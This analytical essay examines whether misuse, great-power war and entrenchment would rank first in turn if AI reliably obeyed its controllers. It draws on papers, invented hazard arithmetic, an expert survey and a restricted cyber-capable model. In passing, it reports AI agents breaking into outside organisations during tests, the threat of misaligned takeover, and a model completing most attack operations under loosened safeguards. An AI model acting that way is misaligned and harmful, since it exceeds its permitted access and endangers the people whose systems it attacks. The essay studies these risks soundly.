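# How the ranking of AI risks may change over time if AI reliably obeys its controllers

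## The dangers that remain when AI obeys, and the claim that they come in order

Much research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its builders or users want. Researchers fear that a very capable system with its own aims could take power from humanity. Solving alignment would remove that fear, but it would leave people in control of extremely powerful tools, which some would use to do harm. Individuals or small groups could use AI to kill on a large scale (misuse). Great powers could go to war. Whoever ended up with the most power could make their position very hard to reverse (entrenchment).

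The sequence claim is that the greatest danger changes over time: first misuse, while defences are immature; then war, when one state is about to pull ahead of the rest; and finally entrenchment, once the contest between states is over.

### Obedience and good purposes

Obedient AI reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever that is. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) counts the technical problem as solved when AIs follow both the intent and the wording of the principles, regulations and instructions they receive, and give people who probe them a faithful account of their reasoning and actions. Such an AI need not love humanity, and it may be able to carry out a harmful order. Barak treats intelligence and obedience as independent, so a system could be brilliant at planning and have no purpose except to comply.

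He expects AI's obedience to be approximate rather than guaranteed, and compares the problem to cryptography. Lengthening an encryption key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially, yet systems meant to be secure still fail because of bugs and disagreement over what "secure" should mean. Nobody yet knows how quickly obedience becomes more reliable as developers use more computing power to improve it.

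This section assumes that AI obeys its controllers, but present systems do not reliably do so. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, OpenAI in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic in disclosures that Anadolu Agency reported in July.

A perfectly obedient AI can still be given harmful orders, and the same system could serve a terrorist, an army or a usurper equally well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an operator cannot use an AI that ignores instructions to set up a dictatorship, because doing so requires a dependable tool. Alignment therefore removes one danger but makes others more feasible. They present this as a tradeoff that varies with context, and they allow that with luck humanity could avoid both an AI takeover and a catastrophe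 of misuse. Still, removing misalignment from today's list of risks would not give an accurate list for a world of obedient AI, because the remaining risks may grow.

Replacing people with obedient AI would also mean losing those who depart from what their institutions expect of them. Barak cites Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence; Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked the Watergate story; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming missiles as a false alarm. He doubts that governments would willingly deploy an AI that behaved the same way.

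One remedy, which Barak suggests, is for AIs in government to follow a specification that puts the constitution and other laws first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Either proposal somewhat changes the assumption that AI obeys its controllers. An AI that refuses an official's unlawful command in effect obeys whoever writes and interprets the rules instead, so a usurper would try to take control of the rules.

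### Misuse, war and entrenchment

Misuse means individuals, criminals or small groups deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Before modern AI, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, then released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The sect had money and the will to kill many more, but it lacked skill, which an obedient AI could supply. The risk also grows as more people gain access to AI. According to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, when many people have a powerful technology, "it only takes one actor" to do great damage.

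To illustrate the danger of great-power war, the same organisation cites an incident from 1962. American ships dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, and its captain, believing that war had begun, wanted to respond with a nuclear torpedo. Another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed the launch. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes several ways AI could make such a crisis more likely or more deadly. Each side may see more at stake if the future comes to look all-or-nothing. New weapons may prove more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems may miscalculate or weaken nuclear deterrence, even without disobeying, since an obedient system can still make errors.

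Entrenchment means that one group's hold on power, or one set of values, has become very hard to reverse. North Korea is a small-scale example. One family has ruled it since 1948, through three generations and a famine. Even that regime depends on soldiers, police and clerks who could in principle refuse. Rulers with enough obedient AI would depend on them much less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe controllers who seize power covertly, or who manipulate a population into accepting them willingly. Barak worries about the surveillance state in particular, though he finds it hard to predict whether AI will shift power towards governments or citizens.

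Authors classify these dangers differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "misuse" for an attempt by an AI's controllers to dominate the world, which belongs under entrenchment if the domination lasts. Anyone comparing estimates of "misuse risk" has to check what each author means by the term.

Obedient AI would leave other dangers besides these three. A companion paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), lists five catastrophic risks, defining a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. According to the paper, alignment eliminates only one of them, takeover by misaligned AI. Two of the other four are misuse for world domination and preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. The remaining two have no obvious place in the sequence. In one, rapid AI progress disrupts society repeatedly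 until its institutions collapse together. In the other, competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until humans have lost control. The sequence claim ranks only misuse, war and entrenchment, so it could be true even if one of these slower processes ranked above all three.

### Three phases and three propositions

Dates would tie the claim to forecasts of how fast AI will advance. The phases take their boundaries from events instead.

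The early phase begins when a leading model first gives a small group a serious chance of causing mass harm, and it lasts while such capabilities spread and defences remain immature. The middle phase begins when one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. It ends when the state gains that advantage or loses its chance of it. In the late phase, the distribution of power has settled. One state may dominate, or several may have reached a balance that none expects to overturn.

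The claim then comes apart into three propositions, in which the danger that "ranks first" is, provisionally, the one most likely to cause a catastrophe in a given year (its hazard rate):

1. While dangerous capabilities spread and defences are immature, misuse ranks above war and entrenchment.
2. When one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, war ranks above misuse and entrenchment.
3. Once the distribution of power has settled, entrenchment ranks above misuse and war.

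Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Misuse could be severe in the early phase and still rank below a nuclear war unrelated to AI. Rivals might not notice that the leader was about to pull away, or might strike a bargain with it. War would then not become the greatest danger in the middle phase, but entrenchment could still follow. If engineered pathogens stayed easy to make and hard to stop, misuse could remain the greatest danger long after the struggle between states had ended.

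These propositions risk being circular, because each phase is defined partly by conditions that favour one of the dangers. For example, it is close to a truism that misuse is high when attackers have new tools and defenders do not. The substantive claim is that misuse is higher than war at that time, which a definition cannot guarantee.

Calling the phases a "sequence" also assumes that they arrive in order, but the events that define them may not. The early and middle phases would overlap if a state approached a decisive advantage while hospitals and power grids were still badly defended. The middle phase might also never come. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals. It might need a much larger lead, which would be hard to gain if rivals could steal its models.

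### How other orderings compare

We found no work that argues for the whole sequence. The claim combines ideas from separate literatures on the spread of dangerous technology, the causes of war and the durability of political power. Several authors put the dangers in some order, but their orderings only partly match this one.

One simple model follows AI through training, deployment and diffusion into the wider economy. Misalignment arises in training, misuse in deployment and "systemic" harms in diffusion, while competition raises the risk throughout. Without misalignment, misuse comes first, which matches the sequence claim. But the model lists authoritarian lock-in under deployment, beside terrorism, and wars that escalate too fast for humans to stop under diffusion, so lock-in comes before runaway war, the reverse of the sequence claim. The model's author also warned that the risks almost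 certainly will not arrive in sequence and that several may come at once. The stages also describe the life of a technology, and each new generation of AI goes through them again.

Katzke and Futerman offer better support for the second half of the claim. They consider a state racing to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a state faces what they call "three successive barriers": war with its rivals, loss of control over the system, and concentration of power at home. An obedient AI would remove the second barrier. War would still come before concentration of power, because rivals who fear the system would have to attack before it is finished. The few people in charge of it would gain a decisive advantage over their own country once it worked.

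That is the order of the middle and late phases, but misuse by small groups does not appear among the barriers. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed, and they conclude that racing would then be self-defeating. They do not estimate which barrier is most likely to make a state fail. In their account, power also begins to concentrate during the race, because a racing state develops its system fast, in secret and without public input, which weakens political oversight.

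Barak's list of dangers has no time order. It contains partial alignment (systems good enough to deploy, with flaws that surface too late), an arms race, a surveillance state, and social upheaval if AI creates more losers than winners in the short term. Full obedience removes the danger of partial alignment. Barak discusses terrorism separately, when he compares offensive and defensive uses of AI. Order matters to him there, because he thinks people will be much better placed if they use AI to strengthen software security and vaccine production before others use it to attack. This is advice about which applications to build first, and if governments and companies took it, the early peak in misuse might be lower or might not occur. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also sorts risks by their source. According to Quartz, his categories begin with the autonomy of AI systems, followed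 by misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Technical Governance Team, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) covers almost the same dangers as the sequence claim: loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. It rates them under four political arrangements, rather than by when each would be greatest. Its ratings for the last three are as follows.

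| Political arrangement | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation of private companies | High | Medium | Medium |
| A US national project to reach advanced AI first | Low | High | High |
| States hold AI back by threatening sabotage | Low | High | Medium |
| An international halt on frontier development | Low | Low | Medium |

These are the judgements of a group that openly favours a halt, and the group did not assume that AI obeys. They suggest a different reason why the ranking might change over time, namely that it depends on political choices and changes only because those choices do. Misuse ranks first under light-touch regulation because powerful models spread widely and few controls exist. War rises when states take over the race or threaten one another's projects. The group thinks light-touch regulation is close to the present situation but expects it to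 end as AI gains strategic importance and governments step in. If threats of sabotage follow, war replaces misuse as the top risk, as the sequence claim predicts. If a national project follows, war also overtakes misuse but shares first place with lock-in. Under an international halt, war never ranks first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pose the most direct challenge to the sequence claim when they write that the risks are "not one-shot". People might prevent catastrophic misuse for years and then suffer it anyway, because the technology, the institutions or the actors had changed. The sequence claim is compatible with this up to a point, since a danger can persist without being the largest, but it fails if the same danger becomes the largest twice. That could happen with misuse if, after power had settled, a new capability gave small groups another means of mass killing. The order would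 then fail even if all three propositions had held until that point.

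## What it means for a risk to rank first

A homeowner is more likely to have a burst pipe this winter than a fire, but the fire would do more damage. Which of them is the bigger risk depends on what "bigger" means, and the same problem arises with misuse, war and entrenchment. There are at least four ways to rank them:

- by hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before;
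- by cumulative risk, the probability that it happens at any time in a whole period;
- by severity, how much people would lose if it happened;
- by reversibility, how far they could later repair the loss.

The word "risk" can refer to different quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its oldest quantitative sense is the probability of an unwanted event. A second sense multiplies that probability by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. By that measure, a 1% chance of 100 million deaths and a 10% chance of 10 million are equal risks, since each amounts to one million expected deaths.

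Severity and reversibility are unlikely to produce a sequence by themselves, because they describe what a catastrophe would be like, which changes slowly. Entrenchment, for example, ranks first on irreversibility by definition. Probabilities can shift within a few years, which is a good reason to state the sequence claim in terms of hazard rates.

Even a hazard rate depends on a judgement about severity, because someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a threshold of 100 million deaths. Many more terrorist plots could kill one million people than could kill 100 million, so raising the threshold from one million to 100 million might move misuse below nuclear war in the ranking, even if the risks themselves stayed the same. For entrenchment, the threshold is a length of time. A dictatorship that lasts thirty years is more likely than one that lasts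 for centuries, so the hazard rate depends on how long a dictatorship must last to count.

### From yearly hazards to cumulative risk

Suppose that the hazard in year 1 is h₁, in year 2 is h₂, and so on. The chance of getting through the first year safely is 1 − h₁, and the chance of getting through all *n* years is the product of the yearly chances. Cumulative risk is whatever remains:

$$R_n = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

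When the yearly hazards are small, their sum is close to the cumulative risk. Two years at 1% give a cumulative risk of 1.99%, and the sum is 2%. The approximation is poor for large hazards. Ten years at 10% sum to 100%, but the cumulative risk is about 65%.

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates. In this example, the early phase lasts 3 years, the middle phase 2 and the late phase 20.

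| Invented example | Early, per year | Middle, per year | Late, per year | Simple sum over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| War | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Entrenchment | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.6% |

For example, the sum for misuse is 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 6.2. The exact formula gives 6.0%, 8.6% and 11.9%, in the same order.

Year by year, this invented world fits the sequence claim perfectly. But over the whole 25 years, entrenchment is the most likely catastrophe and misuse the least likely. The late phase contributes 10 of entrenchment's 12.6 points because it lasts so long.

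The ranking by cumulative risk is also the same whichever phase we calculate it from. At the start of the middle phase, the remaining risk is 12.0% for entrenchment, 8.0% for war and 3.2% for misuse. At the start of the late phase, it is 10.0%, 4.0% and 2.0%. So the sequence claim can be true of hazard rates even if one danger has the highest cumulative risk throughout.

That lead depends on when we stop counting. If we include only the first seven years of the late phase, war is still slightly ahead, at 6.3% against 6.1%. Entrenchment overtakes it in the eighth year, so a claim about cumulative risk means little unless it specifies a period.

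In the example, entrenchment's own hazard peaks in the middle phase, at 1.0% a year, but war ranks first then, at 2.0%. Entrenchment ranks first only in the late phase, after its hazard has halved, because the other two hazards have fallen even further. Evidence that a seizure of power is most likely in the middle phase would therefore not refute the third proposition. Nor would entrenchment ranking first later mean that the danger of it is growing.

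A risk can also come to rank first without changing, because a larger risk falls. If better vaccines and software security cut the early hazard of misuse from 1.0% to 0.1%, war would rank first in that phase at 0.3%, even though no state had become more aggressive.

### Counting what each catastrophe would destroy

So far the example treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that a misuse catastrophe would destroy 10% of the long-run value of the future, a great-power war 30% and entrenchment 80%. "Long-run value" means how well things could go for everyone who will ever live. Suppose also that misuse would kill 100 million people, war 300 million and entrenchment 10 million. Multiplying each hazard by these weights changes which danger ranks first.

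| Ranked by (invented figures) | Early | Middle | Late | Whole 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Misuse | War | Entrenchment | Entrenchment |
| Expected loss of long-run value | Entrenchment | Entrenchment | Entrenchment | Entrenchment |
| Expected deaths | Misuse | War | War | War |

If we rank risks by the long-run value they threaten, entrenchment comes first in every phase. It leads even in the early phase, when its hazard is only a fifth that of misuse, because it would destroy eight times as much value. Over 25 years the expected losses are about 10.1% of long-run value from entrenchment, 2.7% from war and 0.6% from misuse. If we rank risks by deaths, war takes the lead in the middle phase and keeps it. Its expected toll over the whole period is 26.7 million deaths, compared with 6.2 million for misuse and about 1.3 million for entrenchment.

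The ranking depends heavily on the weight of 0.8 for entrenchment. With the other numbers unchanged, the sequence returns if entrenchment would destroy between 12% and 50% of long-run value. Entrenchment leads from the start if the figure is above 50% and never leads if it is below 12%. People could reasonably disagree by that much, and so rank the dangers differently even if they agreed on every probability. Entrenchment could mean a permanent but tolerant government, which might destroy little of the long-run value, or a permanent tyranny, which might destroy nearly all of it.

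Whether to rank risks by deaths or by long-run value is an ethical question that better forecasting cannot settle. Stating the sequence claim in hazard rates avoids that question, so the claim alone cannot establish which danger deserves the most work.

### State risks and step risks

The arithmetic above also assumes that a phase twice as long carries about twice the risk, which is true of only some dangers. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, also called transition risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, such as that of crossing a river, comes from passing into a new condition, and the total does not generally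 depend on how long the passage takes.

People may have to accept a step risk to escape a state risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient faces the danger of surgery once, but the illness grows more dangerous each year they wait.

The EA Forum page suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That fits the fear that a new system will turn out to be uncontrollable. Obedience removes that fear, but the remaining dangers include both step and state risks. Misuse looks like a state risk, because an attack could come in any year in which a small group can make a pathogen that hospitals cannot contain. War has elements of both. Nuclear-armed states could blunder into a war in any year, but if one state nears a decisive advantage, its rivals may have a single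 occasion to decide whether to attack. Entrenchment could happen in the one struggle that settles who holds power, or at any time during a long balance between several powers if one of them upsets it.

This matters for the middle phase. In the invented example, war has a hazard of 2.0% a year for two years, about 4% in all. Suppose the phase lasted six years instead. If war were a state risk, its total would rise to about 12%. If it were a step risk, its total would stay at 4% and its yearly hazard would fall to about 0.7%. That is less than entrenchment's 1.0%, so war would no longer rank first, even though its total risk had not changed. If the phase lasted only one year, the yearly hazard of war as a step risk would rise to 4%.

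The yearly hazard of a step risk therefore depends partly on how quickly the passage happens. Anyone who argues that war ranks first in the middle phase needs to say how long that phase lasts or compare the total risks over the phase.

### A model in which the hazard rises and then falls

The sequence claim requires the dangers of misuse and war each to rise to first place and later lose it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers an economic explanation of how danger could rise and fall in this way. The paper studies existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is a much higher threshold than 100 million deaths.

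Their "cumulative risk" is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, a continuous version of the simple sums above. If the area is X, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the area is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. If it settled at any level above zero, catastrophe would be certain eventually.

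In the model, technology (A) grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses what fraction of this (x) they do consume, and sacrifices the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate δ is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

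where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because β is greater than α, people could always make the world safer by holding their consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Requiring β to be greater than 1 means that each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

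At first people are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future is worth comparatively little. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption. Beyond a certain date the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". It resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

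Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually shrinks exponentially and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ equals 1, the hazard still falls to zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They choose its parameters so that today's hazard is about 0.1% a year. The hazard grows by 2% a year until around the middle of this century and then declines, though by my arithmetic the long-run decline is only about 0.4% a year. The annual hazard never reaches 0.2%, yet the chance of an existential catastrophe from now on is about 35%.

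The same simulation shows that hazard and cumulative risk can move in opposite directions. If technology jumped ten years ahead, the hazard would immediately rise by about a fifth. But humanity would skip ten years of exposure, so its chance of long-term survival would increase by about 0.7 percentage points.

This effect relies on treating the danger as a state risk. In a forum discussion of an earlier version, *Existential risk and economic growth*, one reader imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. The model implied that the hazard would stay constant, but the reader expected it to fall nearly to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. The 2024 paper therefore lets the hazard depend on the speed of technological progress as well as its level. Without a policy response, faster progress may then raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on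 how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If a planner responds optimally, the rise and fall still occur under similar conditions. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

The weakest assumption here is that a planner weighs safety against consumption for the whole world and acts on the answer. The hazard falls because of the planner's choices. The 2024 paper acknowledges that bad policy could reduce or even reverse its results on faster growth, and cites an argument that actual policy is far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard from falling. So could fixing an AI's values before anyone has recognised that growth is making the world more dangerous.

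A single planner is a fair simplification for misuse, since a government that grows richer can buy more vaccines and better network security. It fits war poorly, because rival governments each make their own plans and one side's spending on safety may look to the other like preparation for an attack. For entrenchment, the planner could even be the source of the danger, since a ruler whom nobody can remove may spend heavily on his own survival and little on anyone else's. The model also uses one hazard rate for every cause of existential catastrophe, so it gives a reason to think that the total danger could be temporary, but no reason to expect misuse, war and entrenchment to rank first in any particular order.

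### What experts said when asked to rank AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ranked AI risks directly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey organised by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

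For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or damage to something intangible, such as democracy, on the scale of a civilisation. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

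| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These chances cannot simply be added together, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

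The order of the five means little, since their severity scores are almost identical. The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics, the pressure to race, ties for first on mean severity but ranks fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, its chance of catastrophe drops to 7%, while that of power centralisation drops only to 11%. Overreliance on AI ranks twentieth by severity but ranked eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

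I would not put much weight on the absolute numbers either. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and may be more worried than other experts. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, although they used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths. The problem of weighing entrenchment also arises here, since Saeri and colleagues point out that their scale puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as one million deaths, when it might belong nearer to 100 million.

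The survey covers a single period, so even perfectly calibrated answers could not test the sequence claim. In the invented example, experts who knew every hazard exactly would put the risk over the first five years at 4.2% for misuse, 4.9% for war and 2.6% for entrenchment. War would rank first, but those totals would not show that misuse led for the first three years or that entrenchment would lead later. Five years may also be too short to include the late phase.

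The experts also did not assume that AI obeys its controllers. "Dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, covers harm from misaligned systems and accidents as well as from malicious people, and the published figures do not separate them. The categories also differ from the three dangers in other ways. War between great powers has no category of its own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a lone attacker with a commercial chatbot and a state's autonomous weapons programme, and "power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of wealth that later governments might correct.

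Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating such surveys as AI advances, which would show whether experts change their ranking. To test the sequence claim, researchers would also have to tell participants to assume that AI reliably obeys its controllers, ask about misuse and war separately, and ask for a hazard rate for each phase.

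## Why misuse may peak before defences mature

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a general reason why danger might rise and then fall as people grow richer. The argument for an early peak in misuse is more specific. It compares how fast a dangerous capability spreads with how fast the people it threatens can protect themselves, and it has four premises:

1. A dangerous capability first appears in a few leading AI models, whose developers can restrict access to it.
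2. Within months or a few years it becomes cheap, and almost anyone can get it.
3. Attackers put it to use faster than defenders do.
4. Defenders eventually catch up, and the capability loses most of its power to do harm.

Misuse might never peak if defenders moved as fast as attackers (contrary to premise 3), and it would rise and stay high if they never caught up (contrary to premise 4).

Cybersecurity is the best place to test these premises because attacks are common, AI is already good at much of the work, and companies publish figures on the flaws they find and fix.

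### The adaptation buffer

AI developers spend more and more to train the best models, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Training it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing power. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

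The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this matters for terrorism and crime. A government can track the few companies at the frontier, but it will struggle to stop a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from spreading, because the computing power required keeps shrinking. Toner imagines a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium.

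She concludes that permanent nonproliferation would be oppressive and ineffective, and that governments should instead prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability to almost anyone. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, encourage companies to build defensive tools on the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. They could also lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of powerful models, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities so that the work starts sooner.

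Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how long adaptation takes. Suppose a capability spreads eight months after it first appears, and a hospital needs two years to prepare for it. The hospital is then exposed for 16 months. Now suppose a second capability appears a year after the first and takes just as long to spread and to counter. Attackers can use it from month 20, four months before the hospital is ready for the first. If a new capability arrived every year, the hospital would never be safe, and misuse would plateau instead of peaking.

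Toner accepts that her strategy might fail if AI advances very fast and society faces several new threats at once. New techniques could also make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

Bernardi and colleagues describe more fully what defenders could do with the time. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. "Societal adaptation" means reducing the damage from the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. It can take three forms, which they illustrate with a terrorist cyberattack on critical infrastructure:

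- Avoidance makes the attack harder or costlier to attempt, for example through international agreements to bring attackers to justice.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example through AI tools that protect networks.
- Remedy limits the damage after it succeeds, for example through backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

The risk of a catastrophe can therefore fall even if the software stays insecure. If a city can run its water plant by hand, a successful attack on the plant may not cause many deaths. Bernardi and colleagues compare this kind of adaptation to the decline of pedestrian collisions and smoking in Britain. Some of it happens spontaneously, but much of it takes deliberate effort, such as speed limits and road safety campaigns.

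### Why more effort can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, a 2019 article by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more. The balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. The article uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, more investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. AI could have the same effect as more investment, because it lets each side do much more of what it already does.

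A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose an attacker and a defender search independently, each with chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). When both search badly, the attacker finds few flaws. When both search fairly well, the attacker finds many flaws that the defender missed. When both search extremely well, the defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker finds.

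In practice, defenders do not fix everything they find. If they fix only a share *f* of it before an attack, the probability becomes

$$p(1-fp)$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Exploitable if defenders fix everything they find | Exploitable if they fix 30% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 43% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 70% |

In this simplified version, the danger eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. If they fix less than half, better searching always helps attackers more than defenders.

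The same is true of a head start. Suppose defenders get a better model first and find 90% of flaws while attackers find 50%. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the exploitable share drops from 25% to 5%. If they fix 30% of them, it drops only from 43% to 37%. The value of an adaptation buffer in cybersecurity therefore depends heavily on how fast people can repair software.

The calculation also assumes that a program has a fixed number of flaws. But developers add new ones whenever they add features, so defenders may never find them all.

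### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

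Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. This was a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer, so that these organisations could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

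In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. If he is right, premise 1 fails in this case, because attackers already had similar tools and the buffer had largely gone before the project began.

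Some evidence counts against him. In its May 2026 update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. But Anthropic also acknowledges that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore probably real, but smaller than it appeared at launch.

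Estimates suggest that such a lead lasts a year or less. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the frontier by about eight months. The AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for two leading open-weight models on cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic expected similar systems to become widely available within six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026). Counting from April 2026, the lead would end between August and November 2026 on the AI Security Institute's range, or in December with an eight-month lag. These lags describe earlier models and may not hold for this one, but they make premise 2 plausible on a timescale of months.

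For models that stay on a company's servers, the spread of attacking skills also depends on safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. It tested its Opus 5.5 model 50 times on multistage cyber operations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The standard safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The safeguards for teams that carry out authorised attacks blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50. The public can therefore use a model with strong attacking skills, and only a filter keeps most people from using those skills.

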